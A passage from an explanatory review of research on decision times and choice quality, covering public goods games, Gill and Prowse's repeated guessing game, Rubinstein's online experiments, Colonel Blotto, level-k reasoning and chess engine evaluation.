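| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

The faster half gave more than the slower half only when giving cost little, and much less when it cost a lot. With the original return of 0.5, the faster half gave slightly less, though this difference could easily be due to chance. If fast choices revealed a generous instinct, the faster half should have given more in all three games.

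Krajbich and colleagues also showed that an experimenter can create a difference in speed by choosing which questions to ask. In an older experiment, 41 people had each made 216 choices between $25 immediately and $25 or more later. They took the immediate money 53 percent of the time, and patient and impatient choices did not clearly differ in speed. The researchers then kept only the 140 questions for which they expected the immediate money to be relatively attractive. In this subset, impatient choices took 1.15 seconds and patient ones 1.26, a statistically significant difference that seemed to show that impatience is intuitive. The difference disappeared when the researchers took into account how strongly each person preferred one option to the other.

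Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015), in *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, reached a similar conclusion, although Rand had co-written the original paper. Drawing on seven studies, they argued that decision times mainly reflect conflict between selfish and cooperative motives. People who gave a lot or very little decided faster than those who gave an intermediate amount. People took longer and made more intermediate choices when the researchers made them feel more torn. Encouraging people to rely on intuition made them more cooperative, but it did not affect how torn they felt or how extreme their choices were.

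This explains why some studies found fast choices generous and others found them selfish. Suppose people who give everything or nothing take 10 seconds, and people who give half take 20. If 60 out of 100 players give everything, 20 give nothing and 20 give half, the fast players give 75 percent on average and the slow ones 50 percent. If instead 20 give everything and 60 give nothing, the fast players give only 25 percent on average, even though nobody is deciding more or less intuitively than before.

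A later review, *Cooperation and decision time* (Evans and Rand, 2018), pooled data from 1,454 people and found the same pattern of fast extreme choices and slow intermediate ones. Evans and Rand still believe that intuition favours cooperation, but they now base this on experiments that impose time limits or encourage intuition in other ways, rather than on how long people choose to take.

### Generosity or mistakes?

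A player who misunderstands the rules of the original game can also look generous. Giving nothing earns her the most, so any error will be a contribution. In *Error-Prone Inference from Response Time*, Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund (2018) designed games in which they could identify some of these errors.

In Recalde and colleagues' main experiment, 160 students in Pittsburgh played in groups of four, and each had $10 to keep or contribute. A player earned most by giving $3 in the "Low" version and $7 in the "High" version, whatever the others did. Giving less than that amount reduced both her own earnings and everyone else's. Neither a selfish player nor a generous one would want to do that, so the researchers counted these contributions as mistakes. In both versions, the group earned most if everyone gave $9.

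| | Average given in the Low version | Average given in the High version |
|---|---|---|
| Faster half | $5.54 | $6.08 |
| Slower half | $4.56 | $7.05 |

The faster students looked more generous in the Low version and less generous in the High version. On average, students gave $1.14 less in the Low version and $0.96 more in the High version for each extra minute they took. The faster half gave roughly the same amount in both versions, as if they had not taken in the difference in payoffs, and they made 24 of the 33 mistakes.

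Krajbich and colleagues and Recalde and colleagues both reversed the link between speed and generosity by changing the payoffs, but in opposite directions. When giving became more attractive in Krajbich and colleagues' Zurich experiment, the faster half increased their contributions from 14 to 70 percent and the slower half only from 38 to 58. In Recalde and colleagues' Pittsburgh experiment, the slower half responded to the payoffs instead. The faster students there gave less than the slower ones in the High version, but they should have given more if fast decisions came mainly from people with strong preferences.

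A likely reason for the difference is how well people understood the game. The Zurich game had a simple rule, and Krajbich and colleagues excluded the 29 participants who failed to answer two questions about it correctly, so a fast player probably knew what she wanted. The Pittsburgh students had to find their payoffs in a table with 121 cells, each containing two numbers, and a fast player may not have finished reading it. Short decision times can therefore have different causes even in two versions of the same kind of game.

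It is less certain that mistakes explain the original result. Recalde and colleagues also ran a simple version where, as in the original game, players earned the most by giving nothing. Faster players were not more generous in this version. The faster half gave $3.41 out of $8 and the slower half gave $4.09, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The Pittsburgh results also concern decision quality, since avoiding a contribution that hurts everyone is a reasonable standard for a good choice. By that standard, slower decisions were better, the opposite of the findings in professional chess and the repeated guessing game. The comparison was between different students, so careful students may have been both slower and more accurate. However, the results were similar when Recalde and colleagues randomly gave some students a 35-second deadline and made others wait 35 seconds before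 deciding, which suggests that the time itself also mattered.

"Fast" is relative in all these studies. The faster half in Pittsburgh included anyone who decided within about 41 seconds, which is long enough to deliberate a good deal. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann raise this problem in their survey and advise against drawing firm conclusions yet about how decision times relate to generosity.

### What each remedy leaves

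*Person fixed effects* would remove stable differences between careful and careless students. They require several decisions from each person, but the main comparison in Pittsburgh used only one per person. They also wouldn't change the estimate of −3 in the first exam example, because all of those answers came from the same student.

Controlling for measured difficulty accounts only for the part of the difficulty that the researcher can record. Suppose an exam problem's difficulty is the sum of its length, which the researcher can measure, and its unfamiliarity, which only the student can feel. The student spends two extra minutes for each unit of either. If the researcher compares only problems of equal length, each extra minute still goes with half a unit of unfamiliarity, so the estimate is still −3. The control removes some of the difficulty, but also the differences in time that went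 with it. If the student's times also vary for unrelated reasons, such as noise in the next room, the control reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it.

If an estimate stays the same after a researcher adds controls for difficulty, that is weak evidence that difficulty is not responsible. Sunde and colleagues tried several other measures of how hard a chess position is, and their estimate hardly changed. This makes it less likely that their result depends on one badly chosen measure, but perceived difficulty could still explain it.

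A researcher could instead give the same person the same problem several times, which removes differences between problems without requiring a good measure of difficulty. But the problem may become easier with practice. When Recalde and colleagues had 400 students play ten more rounds of the same game, the share of mistakes fell from 30 percent in the first decision to 8.5 percent in the last round. If people also get faster with practice, their early decisions will be slower and worse, so time and quality will be negatively linked even if thinking longer helps in every round. Even if practice has no effect, a person's slower attempts at one problem can be less accurate if she settles for less evidence as time passes, as we saw with the drift-diffusion model.

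*Randomly assigned time* is the only one of these remedies that makes λ zero on average, whether or not anyone can measure difficulty. But some people miss their deadlines. Evans and Rand point out that excluding them can bring selection back, because those who comply may differ from those who don't, while including them dilutes any effect of the deadline. In two of the studies they review, researchers dealt with this by letting participants practise with the computer interface beforehand.

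A deadline can also cause the same stress as a clock that has almost run out. Suppose an examiner randomly gives students three or eight minutes for each problem, and the five extra minutes of thought raise scores by 10 points, or 2 points per minute. If stress from the shorter limit also lowers scores by 20 points, students with eight minutes will score 30 points more. That difference is 6 points per extra minute, three times the actual benefit of thinking longer.

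## What happens when people think longer than usual in a repeated guessing game?

The guessing game that Gill and Prowse studied put little time pressure on players, who had 90 seconds for each choice and took 27 on average. Each player also made ten choices against the same two opponents, so researchers can compare a player's slower and faster choices in similar circumstances.

### Which number wins a round

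The number closest to 70 percent of the average wins. Suppose the three players pick 10, 20 and 45. The average is 25, so the target is 17.5, and the player who picked 20 wins because her number is closest.

The highest number never wins unless all three players pick the same one, because the target always lies closer to the next number down. Whether the lowest or the middle number wins depends on how far the highest one stands above them. Call the three numbers a, b and h, from lowest to highest. The target is 7(a + b + h)/30, and the lowest number wins if this is less than (a + b)/2, the point halfway between the lower two. That condition simplifies to

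7h < 8(a + b).

With 10, 20 and 45, the left side is 315 and the right side is 240, so the player with 20 wins. If the third player had picked 30 instead of 45, the left side would have been 210 and the player with 10 would have won.

The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose zero. If all the players choose the same higher number, any of them can gain by undercutting it. If their numbers differ, at least one player wins nothing, and she could have won at least a share of the prize by copying the lower of her two opponents' numbers.

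Zero is often still the wrong choice against opponents who pick higher numbers. Setting a to 0 in the condition above shows that a player who picks zero wins outright only if her opponents' numbers are within about 14 percent of each other. She beats opponents who pick 20 and 22, but if they pick 20 and 25, the player with 20 wins. Zero can be a poor choice even when one opponent has settled on it. If the other opponent picks 20, a player who also picks zero gets half the prize, but she would win all of it with any number from 1 to 17.

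In the first nine rounds of the experiment, groups picked three different numbers 1,739 times. The lowest number won outright 1,102 times, the middle one won 633 times, and the two tied four times. The player with the lowest number therefore lost more than a third of these rounds.

### Ten rounds with the same opponents

The players were 780 students at the University of Arizona, in 260 groups of three that stayed together for ten rounds. The winner of each round received six dollars, and players who tied split it. After each round, the students spent thirty seconds on a screen showing the three numbers, the target and everyone's earnings.

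Before the game, the students took a Raven test, which measures abstract reasoning by having people complete visual patterns. Each student then learned whether she and her opponents had scored in the top or bottom half of the room. Gill and Prowse collected these data for an earlier study of how people learn to play the equilibrium, and only later analysed the decision times.

Choices moved slowly towards zero, from an average of about 28 in the first five rounds to about 10 in the last five. Students picked zero in 0.5 percent of the early choices and 11.7 percent of the late ones. But their average decision time stayed within about a second of 27 seconds throughout.

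Response times varied widely around that average. About a quarter of choices took three seconds or less, and about 5 percent came in the last five seconds. Some of the quickest choices may have followed a lot of thought, since players could plan their next number during the thirty-second feedback screen, before the clock started. The recorded time excludes any such planning.

### What the previous round did to decision times

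A student who has just won probably faces a different problem from one who has just lost, so Gill and Prowse sorted choices from the second round onwards into eleven situations. They based these on how much the player earned in the previous round, how her number ranked against the other two, and whether all three players chose zero. For example, if the players chose 10, 20 and 45, the player who chose 20 won with the middle number, and the other two lost with the lowest and highest numbers.

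Some people are slow in every situation, and they might end up in certain situations more often than other people do. To allow for this, Gill and Prowse used fixed effects for each player and each round when they estimated the average time in each situation.

| The player's previous round | Choices | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| All three chose zero, won $2 | 318 | 15.4 |
| Highest number, opponents' numbers differed, lost | 1,739 | 25.2 |
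| Highest number, opponents' numbers equal, lost | 273 | 25.4 |
| Lowest number, lost | 633 | 26.1 |
| Middle number, lost | 1,102 | 26.4 |
| All three chose the same number above zero, won $2 | 123 | 26.7 |
| Shared the highest number, lost | 362 | 26.8 |
| Lowest number, opponents' numbers equal, won $6 | 181 | 27.0 |
| Lowest number, opponents' numbers differed, won $6 | 1,102 | 28.0 |
| Shared the lowest number, won $3 | 546 | 28.4 |
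| Middle number, won $6 | 633 | 30.3 |

Players chose fastest when their group had just reached the equilibrium. They had little left to work out, and 90 percent of groups that played the equilibrium in one round played it again in the next. Choice times in the other ten situations differed by only five seconds, though this difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Players took longest after winning with the middle number. Gill and Prowse suggest that people tend to treat their opponents as a single player and try to choose a number slightly below that player's. Someone who thinks this way expects to win with the lowest number, so winning with the middle one gives them a reason to reconsider. This explanation is plausible, but others would also fit a difference of two or three seconds.

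Gill and Prowse call the average time players take in a situation its *strategic complexity*. By definition, then, players take longer on average in more complex situations. Gill and Prowse acknowledge this, but point out that the definition does not determine how much players differ from one another.

That answers the circularity objection, but average time may still be a poor measure of difficulty. A player who has just lost with the highest number quickly sees that she has to go lower but, as Gill and Prowse note, may not have much idea how much lower. Her situation counts as one of the simplest because she decides quickly, though choosing the right number may be as hard for her as for anyone. She may even decide quickly because she has given up, as people do in Gonçalves's model.

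### Who adjusts their thinking time?

Gill and Prowse estimated a model with two types of players to see how players differ. About 63 percent adjust their thinking time to the situation, taking 1.3 seconds longer when the average time for a situation is one second longer. The other 37 percent take less than 0.2 seconds longer.

These percentages depend on how the researcher sets up the model. With three types of player, 58 percent respond strongly, 31 percent weakly and 11 percent hardly at all. In the 2017 version, Gill and Prowse left out all rounds after a group had reached equilibrium, and about 69 percent of players adjusted. Most players respond to the situation in all three versions, so this conclusion is more reliable than any particular percentage.

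Players who reason more steps ahead are slightly more likely to be the adjusting type, by about 3 percentage points for each extra level on the level-k scale. Raven scores and personality do not predict who adjusts.

Even the players who adjust their thinking time to the situation vary it mostly for other reasons. After the model accounts for the situation, their times still have a standard deviation of 23 seconds, compared with 6 seconds for the other type. By these estimates, the adjusting players account for about 96 percent of the remaining variation in how long people take relative to their own averages. Comparisons of a player's slow and fast rounds therefore mostly reflect the adjusting players, because the others have few slow rounds.

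### Slow players win more

Gill and Prowse first compared people with one another. A player who takes a minute longer on average wins 6 percentage points more of the rounds (standard error 1.9) and earns 38 cents more per round. But few players differ by a whole minute. A difference of one standard deviation, or 22 seconds, is associated with winning 2.2 points more of the rounds and earning 14 cents more per round. A Raven score one standard deviation higher is associated with gains of 3.3 points and 6 cents.

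Average decision time has no clear relationship with intelligence, as measured by Raven scores, or with personality, which Gill and Prowse measured for 270 of the students. But players who reason at level 2 or above take about three seconds longer on average than the rest, so part of slower players' advantage may come from more strategic thinking.

This comparison doesn't show that thinking longer helped them. A student who cares more about the money might spend longer on each choice and also pay closer attention to the feedback, and she might win rounds because of that attention. Gill and Prowse wrote in the 2017 version that unobserved characteristics like this might explain the pattern.

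A reanalysis weakens Gill and Prowse's finding that players who were a minute slower on average chose numbers about 2 lower. Fallucchi, Marietta Leina and colleagues (2024), in *A Comment on the "Strategic Complexity and the Value of Thinking"*, reproduced most of the original findings despite a minor coding error and some missing information. But when they split the sample into quick and slow players, they found no difference in the numbers the two groups chose. Slow players may therefore win more often for some reason other than choosing lower numbers, which would not be surprising because the lowest number often loses in this game.

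### But they win less in their slow rounds

The other comparison is between rounds played by the same person. Suppose a player wins with the lowest number in rounds 2, 5 and 7, and thinks for 15, 20 and 40 seconds in the rounds that follow. Her average after such a win is 25 seconds, so she was 10 seconds faster than usual, then 5 seconds faster, then 15 seconds slower. The researcher asks whether she did worse in the round where she was slower.

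Gill and Prowse combined many such comparisons in the regression

win = λ × decision time + player-situation effect + round effect + error.

The player-situation effect is a separate fixed effect for each player in each situation she faces, so it also removes any advantage she has in one situation but not in another. The round effect removes changes that affect everyone as the game goes on. λ then measures the difference in winning that goes with an extra minute of thinking for the same player in the same situation.

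This estimate has the opposite sign.

| An extra minute goes with | Between persons | Within person and situation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | +6.0 points (standard error 1.9) | −5.9 points (2.8) |
| Earnings per round | +38 cents (9) | −27 cents (15) |
| Number chosen | −2.0 (0.9) | +1.0 (1.0) |
| Data | 780 players | 4,774 choices |

As with Ana and Ben in the quiz, the slower people do better, but each person tends to do worse on her slower decisions.

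A minute is an unusually large deviation in a game where people take 27 seconds on average. A player's time typically differs from her own average by close to 20 seconds, based on the estimated variation for the two types. When she takes 20 seconds longer than usual, her chance of winning all or part of the prize is about 2 percentage points lower, at 41 percent instead of the average 43, and her expected earnings are about 9 cents lower.

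The estimate is also uncertain. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 0.4 points per extra minute to about 11.4, or from 0.1 to 3.8 points for 20 seconds. The result for winning is significant at the 5 percent level, but the result for earnings in cents only at the 10 percent level. Both results describe the same rounds, so they aren't independent evidence.

Part of the uncertainty comes from having few rounds per situation. The 4,774 choices cover 1,763 combinations of a player and a situation, so a player's "usual" time in a situation is based on fewer than three rounds on average. Winning is also a noisy measure of decision quality, because a sensible number can lose to an opponent's odd choice. A researcher could reduce this noise by checking how often each number would have won against the choices of many other groups in the same round.

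### Does moving away from zero explain the losses?

When players take a minute longer than usual, they are also 2.7 percentage points less likely to pick zero and 5.7 points more likely to raise their number from the previous round. Gill and Prowse conclude that players do worse because they move away from the equilibrium.

Choosing zero less often can explain only part of the drop in winning. Even if every missing zero would have won and every number chosen instead lost, the chance of winning would fall by 2.7 points, less than half of the 5.9-point drop. The real effect is probably smaller, because zero often loses to a higher number.

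Raised numbers may matter more. Most groups' numbers fall from round to round, so a player who raises hers will often end up too high. But if these players would otherwise have won 43 percent of the time, and every extra raised number lost, the chance of winning would fall by about 2.4 points. We can't simply add the two figures, because a player who moves off zero has also raised her number. This rough calculation uses imprecise estimates, but it suggests that slow choices also went wrong in other ways. For example, a player may have lowered her number by too little, which Gill and Prowse's two measures would not count as a move away from equilibrium.

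When players thought longer than usual, they moved away from zero mainly after a win. After a full or shared win, an extra minute of thinking went with a 6 percentage point lower chance of picking zero. After a loss, the drop was only 1.3 percentage points and could easily be due to chance. Players who thought longer than usual were also more likely to raise their numbers, whether they had won or lost.

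A player who has just won with zero and then abandons it after a minute's thought may have talked herself out of a good choice. But she may also have noticed that one of her opponents is still choosing high numbers, in which case leaving zero is the right decision, since it could win her the whole prize instead of half. Her distance from equilibrium is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether she made a mistake.

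### Experience, trends and tactics

Players might be both slow and bad at situations that are new to them, which could explain the loss. When Gill and Prowse controlled for how often a player had faced the situation before, the loss per extra minute hardly changed, at 5.7 points.

Players may also improve at different rates, which the general round effects do not capture. Individual trends matter even though average decision time was flat, because Fallucchi and colleagues found that most players became faster as the game went on. When Gill and Prowse allowed each player a separate linear trend, the loss grew to 9.0 points per minute, with a standard error of 3.9. The fall in zeros shrank to 2.0 points and was no longer statistically significant, so missing zeros explain even less of the loss.

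The fast choices of groups that had reached equilibrium do not explain the result either. Without them, the loss is 6.0 points.

Slow players might also be sacrificing one round to gain in later ones. For instance, a player could pick a very high number, hoping that her opponents will go up too and let her undercut them. Gill and Prowse found that after thinking longer in one round, players were on average only 0.8 percentage points more likely to win in the next two rounds. The standard error of 2.2 points is too large to rule out a useful gain, but such tactics are also unlikely because both opponents would have to fall for the trick, and players picked 100 in only 1.4 percent of choices.

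Gill and Prowse also ran a new experiment with 141 students at Purdue University. From the fifth round on, the game continued to the next round with a probability of 50, 75 or 90 percent, depending on the session. If players were sacrificing rounds to gain later, they should have done so more when the game was more likely to continue. The probability of continuing had no detectable effect on the numbers they chose or how long they took to decide.

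### How similar are two rounds in the same situation?

The eleven situations are broad because they are defined by the order of the three numbers but not their size. The winner is in the same situation whether the numbers are 10, 20 and 45 or 1, 2 and 5, but the first set probably comes from a group still far from agreeing on what to do, and the second from one close to equilibrium.

Even if we know the exact numbers chosen in one round, we don't know what the player will face in the next. Suppose she has just won with 20 against 10 and 45. If her opponents now pick 10 and 15, she wins outright with any number from 4 to 9. If they pick 10 and 40, she needs a number from 11 to 24. Every number that wins in one case loses in the other, so she has to judge whether the opponent who picked 45 will now pick a much lower number.

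Gill and Prowse tested whether broad categories had produced the result by dividing the situations further, using bands of ten for the group's average number in the previous round. Players faced 71 of these narrower situations. The loss per extra minute rose to 10.5 points (standard error 4.1). It should have shrunk if differences between groups with high and low numbers had caused the original result.

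However, the narrower comparison uses only 1,925 choices, because a player has to face the same situation in the same band at least twice. Its larger estimate makes it less likely that the breadth of the categories created the loss, but it doesn't show that the original estimate was too small, because those choices may differ from the rest.

To justify using only the previous round, Gill and Prowse also predicted players' numbers in groups that they had left out when fitting the prediction. The previous round explained 21.7 percent of the variation in these numbers, and adding the two rounds before it raised this only to 22.1 percent. But more than three quarters of the variation remains unexplained, and much of it could reflect differences in what players were thinking within the same situation.

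### Would they have done better by stopping sooner?

The circular definition of complexity does not affect the within-person result, because Gill and Prowse compare rounds in the same situation without using that situation's average thinking time. The main problem is that perceived difficulty can still vary between those rounds.

Suppose that 20 extra seconds of thought raise a player's chance of winning by 2 percentage points, but that she takes them only in rounds where she has lost track of what her opponents are doing. If this confusion lowers her chance by 4 percentage points, she will do 2 points worse in her slower rounds, which matches the data. Stopping 20 seconds earlier in those rounds would lower her chance by another 2 points. Confusion could easily have an effect that small, since one wrong guess about an opponent can decide the round.

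Hidden difficulty can produce the loss only if it affects a player more than it affects her opponents. Each group shares six dollars in every round, so a round that confuses all three players equally can't lower their average earnings. A player may have misread the feedback, for instance, or an opponent she thought she understood may have done something unexpected. Such things surely happen, but nobody recorded how often they did in slow rounds.

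*Choice-Process Data in Experimental Economics*, a survey of data on how people reach decisions, links long decision times both to deliberate thought and to options that are hard to tell apart. Deliberate thought may explain why slower players win more, while the difficulty of telling options apart may explain why each player wins less in rounds where she takes longer than usual.

In 2017, Gill and Prowse used the word "overthinking" and suggested that putting too much mental effort into a game could work less well than quicker, more instinctive thinking. By 2022, they instead explained the result by saying that people find some decisions harder than others, and that when reasoning is harder, people can take longer and still get less far, as in Alaoui and Penta's model. Gill and Prowse therefore warned against treating the result as a reason to hurry people.

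The 2022 version still has some of the older language, such as tables labelled with the "effect" of thinking longer than normal. That is a reasonable name for a regression coefficient, but readers could easily mistake it for a causal claim. In the abstract of the 2023 journal version, Gill and Prowse report that a player wins less often and earns less when she thinks for longer than she normally would. They don't mention overthinking or the move away from equilibrium there.

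The later wording is better supported. The experiment provides moderate evidence that players do slightly worse in their slower rounds, but almost no evidence about how they would have done if they had stopped sooner. Making one player choose faster might help or hurt her, but making all three choose faster would leave their average earnings at two dollars a round, because somebody always wins the prize.

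## Do slower players do better in other strategic games?

Slower players in Gill and Prowse's guessing game won more often, and researchers have found similar links in other games. In most of these studies, each person made only one choice per game, so the data allow only comparisons between people.

### Which choices take the longest?

In *Instinctive and Cognitive Reasoning*, Rubinstein recorded how long thousands of students and lecture attendees took to play games on a website. They played for imaginary money, and the times include reading the rules. He calls an action instinctive if people choose it on impulse and cognitive if they have to reason their way to it, and he expected cognitive actions to take longer.

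In one game, 2,029 students chose between two actions. The first paid 2 if the opponent went left and nothing if he went right. The second paid nothing if he went left and 1 if he went right. Whatever the student won, the opponent lost. The 63 percent who chose the first action took a median of 37 seconds, and the rest took 50. The first action earns more on average only if the opponent goes left more than a third of the time, and he has reason not to, because he can lose 2 by going left. Gill and Prowse report that in Rubinstein's later work, the slower action in such a game, which he calls "contemplative", did earn more on average. The pattern was less clear in games where one player's gain is not the other's loss.

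The traveller's dilemma is a game of that second kind. Two players each name an amount from $180 to $300. Both receive the lower amount, and then whoever named more pays $5 to the other. The only equilibrium is for both to name $180, because each can gain by naming slightly less than the other. Rubinstein presented the game to 2,985 people at his lectures.

| Amount named | Share of players | Median time (seconds) |
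|---|---|---|
| $180 | 13% | 87 |
| $181–294 | 14% | 70 |
| $295–299 | 17% | 96 |
| $300 | 55% | 72 |

The slowest group had a good idea, because naming $299 never earns less than naming $300 and earns $4 more against the many people who named $300. But the people who named $180 were also slow, and they could have earned at most $185. A player who quickly named $300 would have averaged at least $260 against the same players. Rubinstein suspects that some of those who named $180 remembered the answer from a course rather than working it out.

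A guessing game with a target of two thirds of the average gave a similar result. Students who guessed 22, the level-2 choice, took a median of 157 seconds, while those who guessed 20, 21, 23, 24 or 25 took 80. The average guess across all 2,423 students was 36.2, which makes the target about 24, so the quick guesses came about as close as the slow one. This comparison is rough because each class had its own target. Any extra understanding the slower students had gave them little advantage over students who probably just picked a number in the twenties.

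### Dividing an army

The largest study of time and success in a single game is Arad and Rubinstein's *Multi-Dimensional Iterative Reasoning in Action*. They used a version of the Colonel Blotto game, in which each player divides 120 troops among six battlefields and wins a battlefield by sending more troops there than the opponent. Neither player wins a tied battlefield. Each player chose one allocation, which then faced everyone else's, and her score was the average number of battlefields she won.

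The players were 4,605 students in 25 countries and 1,928 readers of an Israeli business newspaper. Nobody played for money, but the names of the three best players in each class and the three best readers would be announced. Students who concentrated their troops on three, four or five battlefields took longer and did better than other students.

| Battlefields with more than 20 troops | Share of students | Median time (seconds) | Average battlefields won |
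|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 113 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 12% | 149 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 19% | 163 | 2.59 |
| 3 | 22% | 189 | 2.95 |
| 4 | 26% | 192 | 3.08 |
| 5 | 8% | 182 | 3.15 |

The obvious way to divide 120 troops among six battlefields is to send 20 to each, but this wins no battlefields against others who do the same. A player who sends 24 troops to five battlefields and none to the sixth beats them on all five. Someone who expects that can send 30 troops to four battlefields instead. Players who take longer don't always win more, though. Students who strengthened a single battlefield took longer than those who divided their troops evenly, and won less.

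Players could also gain from small adjustments. Many people used only multiples of ten, so 31 troops often beat 30, and one or two troops could capture a battlefield the opponent had left empty. Students who used numbers ending in 1 or 2 took a median of 214 seconds, compared with 137 for those who used only multiples of ten. The same division, 2-31-31-31-23-2, won among both the students and the newspaper readers.

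Even so, the overall link between time and score is small. In Arad and Rubinstein's regressions, students who took twice as long won 0.08 more battlefields on average, and readers won 0.10 more. When they sorted players into ten groups by time, the fastest three groups did much worse than the slowest two, but the fourth and eighth groups scored almost the same. Rushing seems to lower scores, rather than extra thinking steadily raising them. Some of the fastest players may hardly have read the question.

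Comparing slower and faster students could understate the benefit of thinking, because many students read the rules in a foreign language, which would have added to their times without improving their strategies. It could also overstate the benefit, because students who cared about winning may have been both slower and more careful.

### Offers in the ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Gill and Prowse cite a 2017 study by Brañas-Garza and colleagues in which proposers who thought longer earned more. *Interactive and Statistical Reasoning* (Brañas-Garza, Meloso and Miller, 2013) distinguishes two approaches to an unfamiliar game. A player can try to model how her opponent reasons or recall how people behaved in similar games. A proposer could use either to judge how low an offer the responder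 will accept.

Rubinstein's data suggest one reason why slow proposers might earn more. Of 3,202 people who imagined splitting $100, those who offered half took a median of 43 seconds, and those who offered between $2 and $25 took 56 seconds. When he asked lecture audiences whether they would accept $10, 63 percent said yes. At that rate, a proposer who offers $10 earns about $57 on average, while one who offers half can't earn more than $50. But people may respond differently when the money is real, and if fewer than 56 percent accepted $10, the quicker offer of half would earn more.

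### Do extra steps of reasoning take extra time?

Researchers usually infer how many steps a player reasoned from the number she chose, but she could have guessed it. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier used decision times as a separate check, because in their model a choice that requires more steps of reasoning should take longer.

The participants were 128 students in Cologne, who earned €15.67 on average. In one game, 32 players each guessed a number, and the guess closest to two thirds of the average won €12.50. Choices took about 5 seconds longer for each extra level of reasoning (standard error 1.1), so a typical level-0 choice took 18 seconds and a typical level-3 choice took 33. The link was clearer among students who scored above the median on a test of problems with tempting wrong answers. Among the others, time barely rose with the level, perhaps because some picked high-level numbers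 at random.

These extra steps did not necessarily help. The targets in the four sessions were 27, 28, 29 and 32. The level-1 choice of 33 was closer to the target than the level-3 choice of 15 in every session, and closer than the level-2 choice of 22 in three of the four.

The students also played eight versions of a game with ten boxes in a row. The rightmost box holds 20 points and the others hold less. Each player receives the points in the box she picks, plus a bonus if her box is immediately to the left of her opponent's. A level-0 player takes the 20 points, a level-1 player picks the next box to the left, and so on. Students again took longer over higher-level choices, by about 0.6 seconds per level. The pattern appeared within individual students, not only between fast and slow ones. In the versions where the points fell steadily from right to left, a student with high test scores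 took about 1.7 seconds longer for each level she added to her own reasoning. An unusually slow choice can therefore mean that a person has reasoned further than she usually does, although this earns her the bonus only if her opponent stopped exactly one step earlier.

Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier also varied the bonus. In these versions, doubling it from 20 points to 40 raised the average level of reasoning from 1.51 to 1.71, but students decided 2.4 seconds faster. In versions where all the boxes except the rightmost held the same number of points, the larger bonus made students 1.9 seconds slower. So we can't assume that slower players are trying harder or care more about winning.

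Asking players what they expect is another way to check how they reasoned. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) had 394 students choose strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more in any round by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Two students might both choose to defect in every round, one because she thinks her opponents choose strategies at random and the other because she expects them to defect too. The first reasons at level 1 and the second at level 2, but we need to know their beliefs to tell them apart.

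### Slow people or difficult positions?

Each Blotto player made one choice, so a slow player might be habitually slow or might just have been stuck on this problem. Some evidence suggests that both speed and skill carry over between games. In Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier's experiment, students' average times in the two kinds of box game had a correlation of 0.48, though the games were very similar. Arad and Rubinstein's newspaper readers had also played a simple game in which they tried to ask for exactly one shekel less than their opponent. Of the top fifth of Blotto players, 60 percent had made a choice in that game that suggested one to three steps of reasoning, compared with 46 percent of the rest. Habitually slow people may therefore do better because they are also more skilful or careful, even if each does worse on their own slowest decisions.

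The Race Game shows how a bad position can cause a delay. Suppose two players take turns adding 1, 2 or 3 to a running total, and whoever reaches 15 wins. A player who faces a total of 11 will lose to a competent opponent, because whatever she adds, he can reach 15 on his next turn. Totals of 3 and 7 are also lost, because whatever she adds, he can bring the total from 3 to 7 and from 7 to 11. From any other total she has exactly one winning move.

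If she doesn't know this pattern and checks her three moves in random order, she will find the winning move after two checks on average. In a losing position she has to check all three to learn that none works, which takes 50% longer. According to Gill and Prowse, Gneezy and colleagues found in 2010 that people do take longer in losing positions. Slow moves would therefore be associated with losing, but moving faster would not save a player whose position is already lost. Once she has learned the pattern, she can play perfectly in a second or two, so skill may make her faster.

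Decision times also vary between games. Gill and Prowse cite research in which people chose faster in coordination games, where they gain by matching each other's choices, than in games they could solve by ruling out inferior actions. They also cite a 2020 experiment by Avoyan and Schotter in which people divided a fixed amount of time among several games, and the time they gave each game depended on its characteristics.

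### When is a fast rule also a good one?

Players who meet repeatedly can save time by following a simple rule such as *win-stay, lose-shift*, which means repeating an action that just won and changing one that just lost. Gill and Prowse report that a 2018 study by Spiliopoulos found that this rule was associated with faster choices in a repeated game. Each player had two actions, and the two players' payoffs always added up to the same amount, so one could gain only at the other's expense.

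Whether win-stay, lose-shift is a good rule depends on the opponent. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and the first player wins if the coins match. If she follows the rule, she always shows whatever her opponent showed last time.

| How the opponent plays | She wins with the rule | She could win at best |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats his last choice 80% of the time | 80% | 80% |
| Shows heads 70% of the time, at random | 58% | 70% |
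| Shows heads 50% of the time, at random | 50% | 50% |
| Switches every time | 0% | 100% |

Against an opponent who tends to repeat his last choice, the rule is as good as anything she could work out by thinking longer. She also loses nothing by using it against one who picks heads or tails at random with equal chances, since no strategy can win more than half the rounds on average. But if he favours heads, she would do better to notice and always show heads. The rule is most dangerous against someone who has worked out that she is using it, because he can switch every time and win every round.

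## Are slower moves worse in professional chess?

Most people in these experiments were new to the game they played, and many made only one choice. A professional chess player has studied the game for years and makes dozens of hard decisions in a single game, while a clock records how long each one takes. Sunde and colleagues used these times to compare each player's slower moves with their faster ones.

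### How does an engine score a move?

A chess engine scores a move by the position it leads to if both players then play their best moves. Suppose White has two possible moves. After the first, Black has one reply that leaves White 1.5 pawns ahead and another that leaves her 0.2 pawns ahead. After the second, his replies leave her 0.6 or 0.5 pawns ahead. The engine uses Black's best reply in each case, so it scores the first move at +0.2 and the second at +0.5. It recommends the second, although the first would turn out better if Black made a mistake.

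The engine repeats this procedure for many moves ahead. At the end of each sequence of moves, it estimates who is ahead from factors such as the remaining pieces and king safety. A score of +1 traditionally meant an advantage of about one pawn. In recent versions of Stockfish, the free engine used in the study, +1 means a 50 percent chance of beating an equally strong opponent, according to its documentation.

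Sunde and colleagues set the Stockfish engine to a search depth of 22, which they describe as 22 moves ahead. Stockfish counts White's move and Black's reply separately, so a depth of 22 is 11 moves by each player.

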